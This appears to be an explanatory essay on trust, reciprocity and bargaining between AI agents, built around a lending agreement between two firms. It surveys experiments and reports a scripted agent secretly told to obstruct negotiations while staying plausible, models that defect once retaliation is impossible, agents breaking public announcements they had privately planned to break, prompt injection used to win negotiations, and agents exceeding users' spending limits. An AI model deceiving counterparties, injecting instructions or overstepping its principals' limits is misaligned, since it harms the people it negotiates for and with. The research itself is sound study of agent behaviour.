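But suppose an untrustworthy agent would behave perfectly until the stake is large. Then two good loans were certain whether or not the agent was trustworthy, so the probability that it is trustworthy stays at 0.5, and two hundred good loans wouldn't change it. The beta formula gives 0.75 after two good loans in both situations, because its only inputs are outcomes.

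A cheat will wait to betray only if it gains more by waiting, and the forecaster's agent can influence this by choosing how fast the stakes rise. Suppose the chance of another dealing is 0.9 and a betrayal ends the relationship. The cheat then does better by waiting if the next stake is more than 1/0.9, or 1.11, times the present one. To make the cheat reveal itself early, the agent can raise the stakes by at most 11 per cent per dealing, so going from one machine to a hundred takes about 44 dealings. At one dealing a month, that is longer than the two-year agreement. Dealing more often doesn't help if the risk of a break-up accumulates evenly over time, because each step then has to be smaller. If the cheat also gains from its honest dealings, the stakes have to rise even more slowly.

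The party under suspicion can also try to earn trust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, writing about mistrust between states, studied reassurance, meaning gestures that sacrifice so much that an untrustworthy party would be unwilling to make them. The studio's agent might lend fifty machines in a storm before receiving anything in return. The loan would be convincing if a cheat could hope to take only thirty machines later, but less so if it could take a hundred.

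### Breakdowns and bad intent

A missed month lowers the estimate by the same amount whether the studio's cooling failed or its agent sold the time to someone else. Teacy and colleagues deliberately count both, because they want to estimate whether a counterparty is willing and able to do what it agreed. A single number may be enough to predict whether the next simulation will finish, but it isn't enough to decide what to do about a poor record. A backup protects against a cooling failure, which is no more likely when the loan is large, but an agent looking for a chance to cheat becomes more dangerous as the stake grows.

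The timing of failures gives some indication of whether they were deliberate. Suppose the studio missed 2 months out of 20, and both were among the 5 months when outside customers paid unusually well for rendering. If failures struck at random, this would happen only one time in 19. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the failures were deliberate, because busy months also put more strain on the machines. The forecaster's agent could keep separate counts for well-paid months and ordinary ones, but each count would then rest on fewer dealings.

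### Can language models form such estimates and use them?

In the older models, the programmer defines what counts as a good dealing. Agents built on language models have to judge this from long conversations, in which a party can present obstruction as a matter of principle. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used a framework called TASMAN to test how well agents make this judgment.

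Five agents negotiated over local projects, such as permits for small freight hubs on city kerbs. They played a logistics company, a transport department, a couriers' guild, a residents' and digital rights coalition, and an aviation safety board. Each negotiation covered five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total score below which it was better off without a deal. The agents took turns proposing deals, and a deal passed if at least four of the five accepted it. The negotiation failed if no deal passed within 15 rounds.

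The safety board's agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while staying plausible. In every negotiation, between 7 and 10 of the possible deals were acceptable to all four honest agents, who could have passed any of them without the safety board's vote.

The same five parties negotiated 20 times in a row. The agents kept no transcripts, so they carried only their trust estimates from one negotiation to the next. In one setting, two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to reject deals that barely cleared their minimum, and the other two were more willing to settle. In the other setting, one was a hard bargainer and three were more willing to settle. Sarker and colleagues ran each series ten times, for a total of 200 negotiations per condition.

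They compared three ways of forming estimates:

- **Beta formula.** The model counted good and bad events for each party, and a program computed the estimate with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Firmness didn't count as bad, but raising a new objection without explanation after others had met the old one did.
- **Rubric.** The model scored each party on five measures, such as how often it voted against proposals that failed by a single vote and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It then updated a moving average with 0.7 on the past.
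- **Free-form judgement.** The model chose its own criteria and used the same moving average. It gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise.

Most results are for reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek and GPT models with reasoning reached agreement at least 94 per cent of the time even without trust estimates, which left little room for improvement. Models without reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum.

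#### Spotting the obstructor

With two hard bargainers, the honest agents rated the obstructor strictly below everyone else in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Over all 20 negotiations, the best method depended on the model. Using free-form judgement, Gemini picked out the obstructor in about 98 per cent of assessments, but Grok did so in only 75 to 89 per cent. Using the rubric, Gemini picked it out in 74 to 77 per cent and Grok in 96 to 97 per cent. The beta formula came second for both, at 90 to 95 per cent, so it seems the safest choice for an agent whose model may change.

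A model can easily mistake toughness for bad faith. When Gemini used the rubric and voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. Agents in different roles could also read the same behaviour in opposite ways. When Grok used free-form judgement with guidance on using trust, its hard bargainers gave the obstructor an average trust score of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant refusal as a sign of reliability.

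#### Reaching agreement

Some agents saw only their scores and a definition of trust. Others also received guidance, for example that an acceptable deal from a trusted party is probably close to the best on offer, and that a distrusted party's vote may already be lost. Two control groups received this guidance with useless scores. In one, every score stayed at 0.5, and in the other the researchers drew new scores at random before each negotiation. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

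| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust estimates | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |
| Beta formula, scores only | 53.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Beta formula, with guidance | 50.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 68.5 |
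| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, with guidance | 45.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| Free-form, scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Free-form, with guidance | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

Sarker and colleagues found no rise in agreement that they could distinguish from chance when they used trust scores alone. With guidance, Grok reached 9 to 23 points more agreement than without trust estimates. Gemini gained much less, and showed no clear gain with two hard bargainers, although its free-form estimates were the most accurate.

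The controls suggest that the guidance needs real information to work. Fixed scores lowered agreement by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four columns. Random scores made no statistically clear difference, although agreement rose 10 points with them for Grok with one hard bargainer. Some of Grok's 23-point gain in that setting might therefore have come from the bargaining advice. Its free-form gain there was still 13 points when compared with random scores, clearly above zero.

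#### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with the trust estimates it has and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, so they measured a lower limit on the gap. They took the estimates that Grok had formed without guidance and gave them to guided Grok agents. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so better use of the same estimates would have avoided at least 30 to 47 per cent of the failures. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been chance. Letting the guided agents form their own estimates made no clear further difference.

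In most failures, an honest agent proposed a deal that all the honest agents could accept, but one hard bargainer voted it down together with the obstructor. That bargainer had usually identified the obstructor, but it noticed in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote was decisive because the obstructor was certain to refuse. In one case, an agent trusted the proposer but rejected a deal worth 77 points to hold out for one worth 92. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust estimates in 74 to 94 per cent of these decisive refusals, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok.

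With milder instructions, the agents might have had a smaller gap. Sarker and colleagues told the hard bargainers to reject barely acceptable deals unless they had strong evidence that the others wouldn't concede more, and the guidance covered when to treat trust as such evidence.

### From five parties to two

If the studio's agent secretly wants no agreement, the forecaster's agent can't form a majority without it, because there are only two parties. The most useful advice in the experiment therefore has no equivalent in a pair. Several of the rubric's measures, such as how often a party rejects what most others accept, also don't apply.

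Having only one counterparty also makes an obstructor harder to detect, because the agent has nobody to rank it against and must rely on the trust estimate alone. In TASMAN, an agent succeeded if it ranked the obstructor last among four counterparties. Under the beta formula, the obstructor's average stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that every stranger starts with. It stood out because the honest parties had risen to between 0.75 and 0.80. The forecaster's agent would see only that its counterparty had failed to earn trust, which could equally be true of an honest firm with hard terms.

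The obstructor also had to act in every negotiation, because it lost whenever a deal passed. It therefore left evidence from the start. A cheat that behaves well until the stake is large would not, so the high detection rates are no reason to expect that agents would recognise one.

The gap between having an accurate estimate and acting on it probably carries over, since it arises inside a single agent. The forecaster's agent might correctly rate the studio at 0.9 and still refuse every loan that falls slightly short of what it wants. An operator can reduce this risk by specifying what the agent should do at each level of the estimate, but the levels have to suit the formula that produces the estimate. If the operator requires 0.8 before any loan, even honest parties could be refused, because the beta formula as used in TASMAN rated them, on average, at or just below 0.8 after 20 negotiations.

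## How trust forms, breaks and recovers in experiments

Sarker and colleagues found that an agent can have an accurate trust estimate and still not act on it. Other researchers have measured agents' behavior instead of their estimates. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) did this by making agents pay to check each other's work.

### The escape room

In Chen's game, four agents, A, B, C and D, have to escape from a locked room. The password has four parts, each the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows the answer to only one puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

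In each round, an agent can pass, verify a puzzle or volunteer a password. Verifying costs one coin and lets the agent solve the puzzle itself. If its answer differs from its teammate's, both remain as competing answers. If a volunteer submits the right password, every surviving agent escapes, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number of coins it has left if it escapes, or zero if it dies.

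The same model plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that determines whether its answer is right. The others can only infer D's mistakes from a conflicting answer to D's puzzle or from a volunteer's death.

Some models check a lot whoever they play with, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. The agents with memory carried a running summary from game to game. For these agents, Chen varied the games in which D failed: none, game 1, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. Every series with failures lasted 11 games, and Chen ran each one ten times per model. The series without failures had only five runs.

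| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
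| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked about 60 to 85 per cent less than the same models without memory. GPT-5.4-mini checked 41 per cent less, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

### What a failure does

When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, the agents went back to checking. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. Both still checked D far less than they would have checked a stranger.

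A failure in the first game affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking D as if it had no memory, even after the ten good games that followed. Sonnet was at the other extreme, making 2.19 checks per game after the failure and 2.20 without one. GPT-5.1 and Opus were in between. Chen describes all the capable models as checking much more than they did with a flawless partner, but that isn't true of Sonnet.

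Chen also distinguishes models that focus their checks on the agent that failed from models that recheck the whole team. After D failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D, while the two Claude models spread theirs as they did without memory. This difference seems to apply only to single failures. When D failed in both games 1 and 2, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at it.

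The timing of two failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D after D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent after D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The timing affected whom the agents checked, but the total number of checks stayed almost the same. Part of the gap for Opus comes from averaging, since three of the games in the second figure took place before D's second failure. If Opus treated D in those games as it did after a single failure, its share after the second failure would be about 43 per cent, still clearly lower than 53.

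Chen suggests that the agents carry trust as a compressed story. Two failures in a row, unlike two scattered ones, fit the story that D is unreliable. By contrast, the plain beta formula, which only counts successes and failures, gives 0.77 for both records after 11 games. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the record with scattered failures scores slightly lower (0.79 against 0.80) because one of its failures is more recent. Chen's explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because Chen didn't vary how the agents wrote their summaries.

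A good record before the failures helped D with one model and perhaps hurt it with two others. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three good games, and 55 per cent if D had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 instead checked D more after the later failures (92 per cent) than after the early ones (82 per cent), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro (43 and 21 per cent). Chen reads this reversal as a stronger reaction to a broken record. Recency could also explain it, because the failures in games 4 and 5 were three games closer to the end than the early ones.

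### The model that never stopped checking

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in all six conditions. In the series with failures, its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 74 to 84 per cent for the other models. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99 per cent of the Gemini agents' deaths. GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the highest score throughout.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible wouldn't make them safe. That seems right wherever delay is harmful, but delay is deadly in the game, while in the lending agreement a forecaster's agent that spends an extra day checking the studio's output loses only that day. The link between checking and dying also may not be causal, because an indecisive model will both check more and volunteer less.

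Among the other models, the best policy depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per game with a flawless D, almost as much as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet scored 3.08 with a flawless D and dropped only to 2.71 when D failed in the first two games.

### Is less checking really trust?

Chen argues that the models didn't check less simply because they had learned that checks are expensive. An agent that had learned this would check less whatever D's record was, Chen says, but these models checked more after D failed. Better puzzle-solving doesn't explain the pattern either, since the puzzles were equally easy in every condition, and comparing against the memoryless baseline controls for differences in natural caution.

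These replies work well for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus. They are weaker for Sonnet, whose total didn't rise after early failures.

A bigger problem is that most of the checks that disappeared were on agents other than D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made 2.80 checks per game, only about 0.2 of them on D's puzzle. With a reliable D it made 2.38 fewer, so over nine tenths of the reduction came from checking copies of itself less. The measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team, or possibly just a routine the team has settled into. One Opus agent explained its decision by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escapes in one round. Two agents built by different firms might not find such a routine as easily as three copies of one model would.

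Still, watching how agents act is a better way to measure trust than asking them whom they trust. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all now superseded, various reasons to trust a partner, such as a few rounds of friendly small talk. They then compared the models' answers to a psychological questionnaire on trust between couples with how much the models invested with the partner and how easily the partner persuaded them. The trust reported in the questionnaire was either barely correlated with this behavior or had a strong negative correlation with it.

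Chen's results concern simple sums and have wide margins of error because there were so few runs. Chen had reported excess checking after failures in an earlier preprint on single models, *Trust under fire* (2026), but no other group appears to have repeated the escape-room experiment. More importantly for treaty-like agreements, D had nothing to gain by being wrong. Its errors resemble a cooling failure at the studio, and an agent that handles such failures sensibly may respond quite differently to a partner that sells the promised machine time to someone else.

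### When the other side gains by defecting

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma cover that second case. In an early and influential study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected permanently, a strategy called grim trigger. This finding no longer describes language models.

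*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time when its partner had just cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent when its partner had just defected. Gemini 3 Flash was even less forgiving, cooperating 84 per cent of the time after cooperation and 0.3 per cent after defection.

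The cooperation rates don't quite support Affonso's description of Opus as a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders. Affonso also classes GPT-4.1 as a reciprocator, although it cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, compared with 2.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates couldn't distinguish the two types anyway, because tit-for-tat and the grim trigger differ only once the partner starts cooperating again.

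*Nicer Than Humans*, a 2024 study of models since superseded, has a more useful measure of forgiveness. It counts the times a player kept punishing a partner that had defected but then returned to cooperation. For the forecaster's agent, what matters is whether the forecaster will ever lend again if the studio misses May but lends in June.

Affonso also measured how cooperation changed between generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A counterparty can therefore become much more or much less cooperative when its model is upgraded.

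### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two papers from 2025 suggested that models that reason at length before answering cooperate less than models that don't. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found this in all four model families it tested, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. When OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o played in the same group, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and the group as a whole earned less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) came to a similar conclusion about public goods games, in which each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a shared pool.

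Newer results don't fit this pattern. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated 52 to 57 per cent of the time. The older models without reasoning ranged from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5.

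The reasoning models were also better at telling partners apart, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one. In a control game where cooperating was always best for the player, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the older models did so about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' apparent kindness or spite may therefore have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

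De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size and training, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Affonso's data allow a more direct comparison because they include two models both with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. These are small models in one set of games, but on this evidence reasoning has little effect on cooperation and the developer's training has a large one.

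Group games may still differ from two-player games. In a group of five, it is hard to punish a free-rider without hurting the others, so a model that thinks ahead has more reason to defect than it would in a pair.

### Apologies and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents try to repair a relationship. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and made its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points.

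The table covers the rounds in which one agent had defected against a cooperating partner. The two middle columns come from the first experiment and give cooperation rates after the offender apologised. The last two columns come from the second experiment.

| Model | Offender then cooperated | Victim then cooperated | Apologies with compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
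| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved much like the players in game theory who make amends for a mistake. The offender went back to cooperating even though the victim often retaliated. When the offender paid compensation, the victim always cooperated too. With Gemini, victims often defected when the offender apologized without paying, which suggests that the payment helped. But the agents chose when to pay, so the paid and unpaid cases may have differed in other ways, and there were only eight cases.

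Compensation didn't have this effect for the other two models. Both Claude agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases without payment, but in only 3 of 14 with it. Confusion may explain some of this difference, since Claude agents occasionally proposed "cooperating" on the option that meant defection. Mistral agents' apologies were almost useless for predicting what would happen next. In the first experiment, they apologised even when they were the victims, and when agents had no information about earlier rounds, all 30 of these cases ended with both sides defecting.

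The payments were also a smaller sacrifice than they sound, because the game ended after the next move and the lost points never affected anything. If the studio's agent offered the forecaster fifty free machines to make up for May, it would be giving up something of real value, so the forecaster should take the offer more seriously.

### Announcements between different models

Ufeoshi and colleagues always paired agents that ran on the same model. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combined different models, in groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each. Before each move, every agent wrote a private plan and then publicly announced what it would do.

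How often agents broke their announcements depended on the game as much as on the model. GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of them when the group was splitting a restaurant bill and 15 per cent in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already privately planned over 90 per cent of the breaks.

However, agents can break an announcement without betraying anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Trust between copies of a model can also grow after a bad start. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, and their rating of trust in each other rose from 1 to 2.9 out of 5.

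Mixed groups didn't correct themselves in this way. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. This created a payoff gap in the first round that lasted through all ten, even though the losing agents saw every announcement and every move. If the forecaster and the studio use different models, experience alone may not teach their agents what the other means by "we will free a hundred machines."

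### Where the designs agree and where they clash

In both Chen's cooperative game and the prisoner's dilemmas, the larger recent models respond strongly to a partner's record, while some small ones barely respond. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking a flawless teammate, and GPT-5 Nano kept defecting against cooperative partners.

The experiments seem to disagree about forgiveness. Opus 4.6 greatly reduced its checking of a teammate even after that teammate had failed once, but it almost never cooperated immediately after a defection. Much of this difference comes from what was measured, since Chen averaged over ten games after the failure, while Affonso looked only at the next round. The stakes also differ, because an agent that keeps checking can rely on a partner a little at a time, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to risk the full loss to cooperate at all.

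Results for Gemini 3 in the last round conflict. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with a generous partner that had a good reputation. The versions may differ, but the results more likely conflict because Affonso's players had no information about reputation. Claude models often cooperated to the end in both studies, and GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, even against generous partners.

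Results on changing partners also conflict. Tewolde and colleagues saw cooperation fall, but *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found that several open-source models cooperated over 80 per cent of the time with partners that changed from round to round. People cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Such models aren't responding to the chance of meeting again, so δ is a poor predictor of whether they will keep a promise. They would also be easy to exploit.

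An agent that trusts readily isn't necessarily trustworthy. GPT-5.1 was the quickest to stop checking a reliable teammate, while the closely related GPT-5.2 cheated generous partners as soon as those partners could no longer retaliate. Before the forecaster hands the studio an important simulation, it should therefore test how the studio's model behaves when it can break an agreement without consequences, rather than rely only on a record of smooth teamwork.

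## How agents negotiate terms and write them down

Even two agents that trust each other have to agree on what each will do. Patient agents that interact repeatedly can sustain many arrangements, some much better for one side than the other, so repetition alone doesn't determine which one they choose. Bargaining theorists try to predict that choice, starting from what each party would do without a deal.

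### Splitting the gain

Suppose the studio's agent offers to sell the forecaster's agent a block of machine time. The studio could use the machines for a rendering job worth $910, so its agent won't accept less. The forecaster could rent the same capacity from a cloud provider for $1,000, so its agent won't pay more. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and the agents are bargaining over how to split the $90 difference.

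In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a price p, the product is

(p − 910) × (1,000 − p),

which is largest halfway between the limits, at $955. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, such as leaving no alternative that both sides prefer and treating identical parties alike, and proved that only this rule meets all of them. A later version allows unequal bargaining weights. If the seller's weight is w and the buyer's is 1 − w, the price is 910 + 90w.

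A better alternative to a deal can improve a party's terms as much as a better argument can. If another customer offers the studio $950 for the same machines, the equal-weight price rises to $975. The rule also helps the firms choose a lending agreement. Without a deal, each firm gets 1 unit a month. Even lending gives each firm 2, so the product of their gains is 1 × 1 = 1. If the forecaster lends only two months in three, it gets 2.33 and the other firm gets 1.33, for a product of about 0.44. Both arrangements can last, but Nash's rule selects the even one.

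Nash's rule doesn't describe how the parties get there. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did this in 1982 with a model in which the two sides take turns to make offers. Refusing an offer is costly, for instance because the talks may break down. Let q be the chance that they survive a refusal, and x the share of the $90 that goes to whoever makes the offer. The responder could refuse and make the next offer itself, which is worth qx to it. The proposer has to leave it that much, so x = 1 − qx, or

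x = 1/(1 + q).

With q at 0.9, the proposer gets 53 per cent. The price is $957 if the studio's agent makes the first offer and $953 if the forecaster's does. As q approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches Nash's $955.

Agents can exchange offers within seconds, so it should hardly matter which one makes the first offer, and each side's impatience matters more. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the gain from a deal by 5 per cent for the studio and by 10 per cent for the forecaster, which is more impatient because a storm is coming. The price is then $972 if the studio's agent opens and $969 if the forecaster's does. Faster rounds bring both prices to about $970 but don't remove the effect of the forecaster's greater impatience.

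All these calculations assume that each agent knows the other's limit. In practice, the studio's agent would like the forecaster's agent to believe the rendering job is worth $980. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both limits are private and a deal might not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Some deals will fail because both sides hold out for too much.

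When an agreement has several terms, each agent can give up something its principal values less for something it values more. Suppose priority during storms is worth 8 to the forecaster and means a loss of 3 for the studio, while priority before a film is due is worth 8 to the studio and means a loss of 3 for the forecaster. Each firm gains 2.5 if they split priority evenly in both periods, but 5 if each has full priority in the period it values more. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling, and it requires each agent to reveal something about what its principal wants.

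### How agents bargain in experiments

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the first-hand account of the trades in employees' belongings, also describes a hidden comparison between models. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, and the answers became instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting anyone, although the participants exchanged goods in only one. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

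Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

The participants barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for lasting agreements, because a firm whose agent concedes too much each month may never see a reason to reopen the terms.

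Asking an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and most of the gap disappeared once Anthropic allowed for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. However, participants chose their agents' bargaining style themselves, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

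Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Agents traded the books after five-minute chats with the employees. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Anthropic also used the book exchange to check how well the agents knew their owners' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. The forecaster's agent would have the same problem if nobody had told it how much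 a delay to the hurricane forecast matters.

The advantage of a stronger model seems smaller for ordinary retail goods. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more. In Project Deal, the difference was roughly 12 per cent of the average price. One possible reason is that retail goods, unlike a used folding bike, have a known price that gives both agents an anchor. The Stanford article also warns that agents don't always keep to the limits their users set, such as a $1,000 spending ceiling.

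Instructions mattered in a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition modeled on Axelrod's tournament, which invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated model. Each agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. They haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated two agreements with several terms, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate.

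Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often. In negotiations with several terms, they also earned more points overall, because an agent earned little when talks failed. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. The other agents also rated warm counterparts more highly. These ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those people gave after negotiating with the agents.

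This is compatible with Anthropic's findings. The competitors spent days refining their instructions, whereas Anthropic's participants mentioned a preferred style in an interview. Because every competitor used the same model, the tournament also couldn't measure how much a better model would have helped.

Two techniques without a close parallel in human bargaining also proved effective. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which has an agent reason in writing before it answers. The other was prompt injection, where an agent plants text in its message that the counterparty's model obeys as an instruction. Prompt injection might win a good price in a single sale, such as that of a chair, but during a two-year agreement the victim's principal would have plenty of time to find the injected text in the logs.

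### What a lasting agreement has to specify

The forecaster and the studio need terms that still make sense after a storm, a missed month and a model upgrade, whereas the sale of a chair is a single exchange. The table gives a possible draft.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Duties | Each firm frees 100 machines a month within an hour of a request. The forecaster has priority during storm warnings. |
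| Duration | The agreement renews every month unless one firm cancels. |
| Signs of breach | Fewer than 100 machines answer a test signal one hour after the request. |
| Remedies | Lending stops for two months, unless the firm at fault makes up the missing hours within ten days. |
| Amendment | Both agents sign the new wording. Larger changes also need both firms' approval. |
| Exit | Either firm gives a month's notice, and jobs already running may finish. |

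The duties belong to the firms, so a new model inherits them, and the agreement renews monthly so that no month is known in advance to be the last. Both agents can observe the sign of a breach, whereas they couldn't directly observe whether a firm had kept a promise to "make reasonable efforts". The option to make up missing hours keeps both firms from losing two months of lending over a cooling failure. States often add an escape clause to treaties, which lets a party suspend a duty in an emergency.

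Amendments need particular care because agents can renegotiate with so little effort. If either agent could reopen the terms every hour, a persistent one might pressure the other into concessions, and the written terms would soon have little force. Limiting how often the agents may propose changes, or requiring human approval for changes above a threshold, would slow this down. The threshold depends on how much authority each firm has given its agent, for example in a signed mandate.

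### Commitments as data

An agent with a long text still has to work out what it owes today. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a way to represent this as data. A commitment records who owes what to whom, and on what condition. In its usual form it has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, duty).

The storm clause becomes C(studio, forecaster, storm warning and request, 100 machines within an hour). The studio owes nothing until both a warning and a request arrive. Its duty then becomes unconditional, and it discharges that duty by freeing the 100 machines within an hour. If it doesn't, it is in breach.

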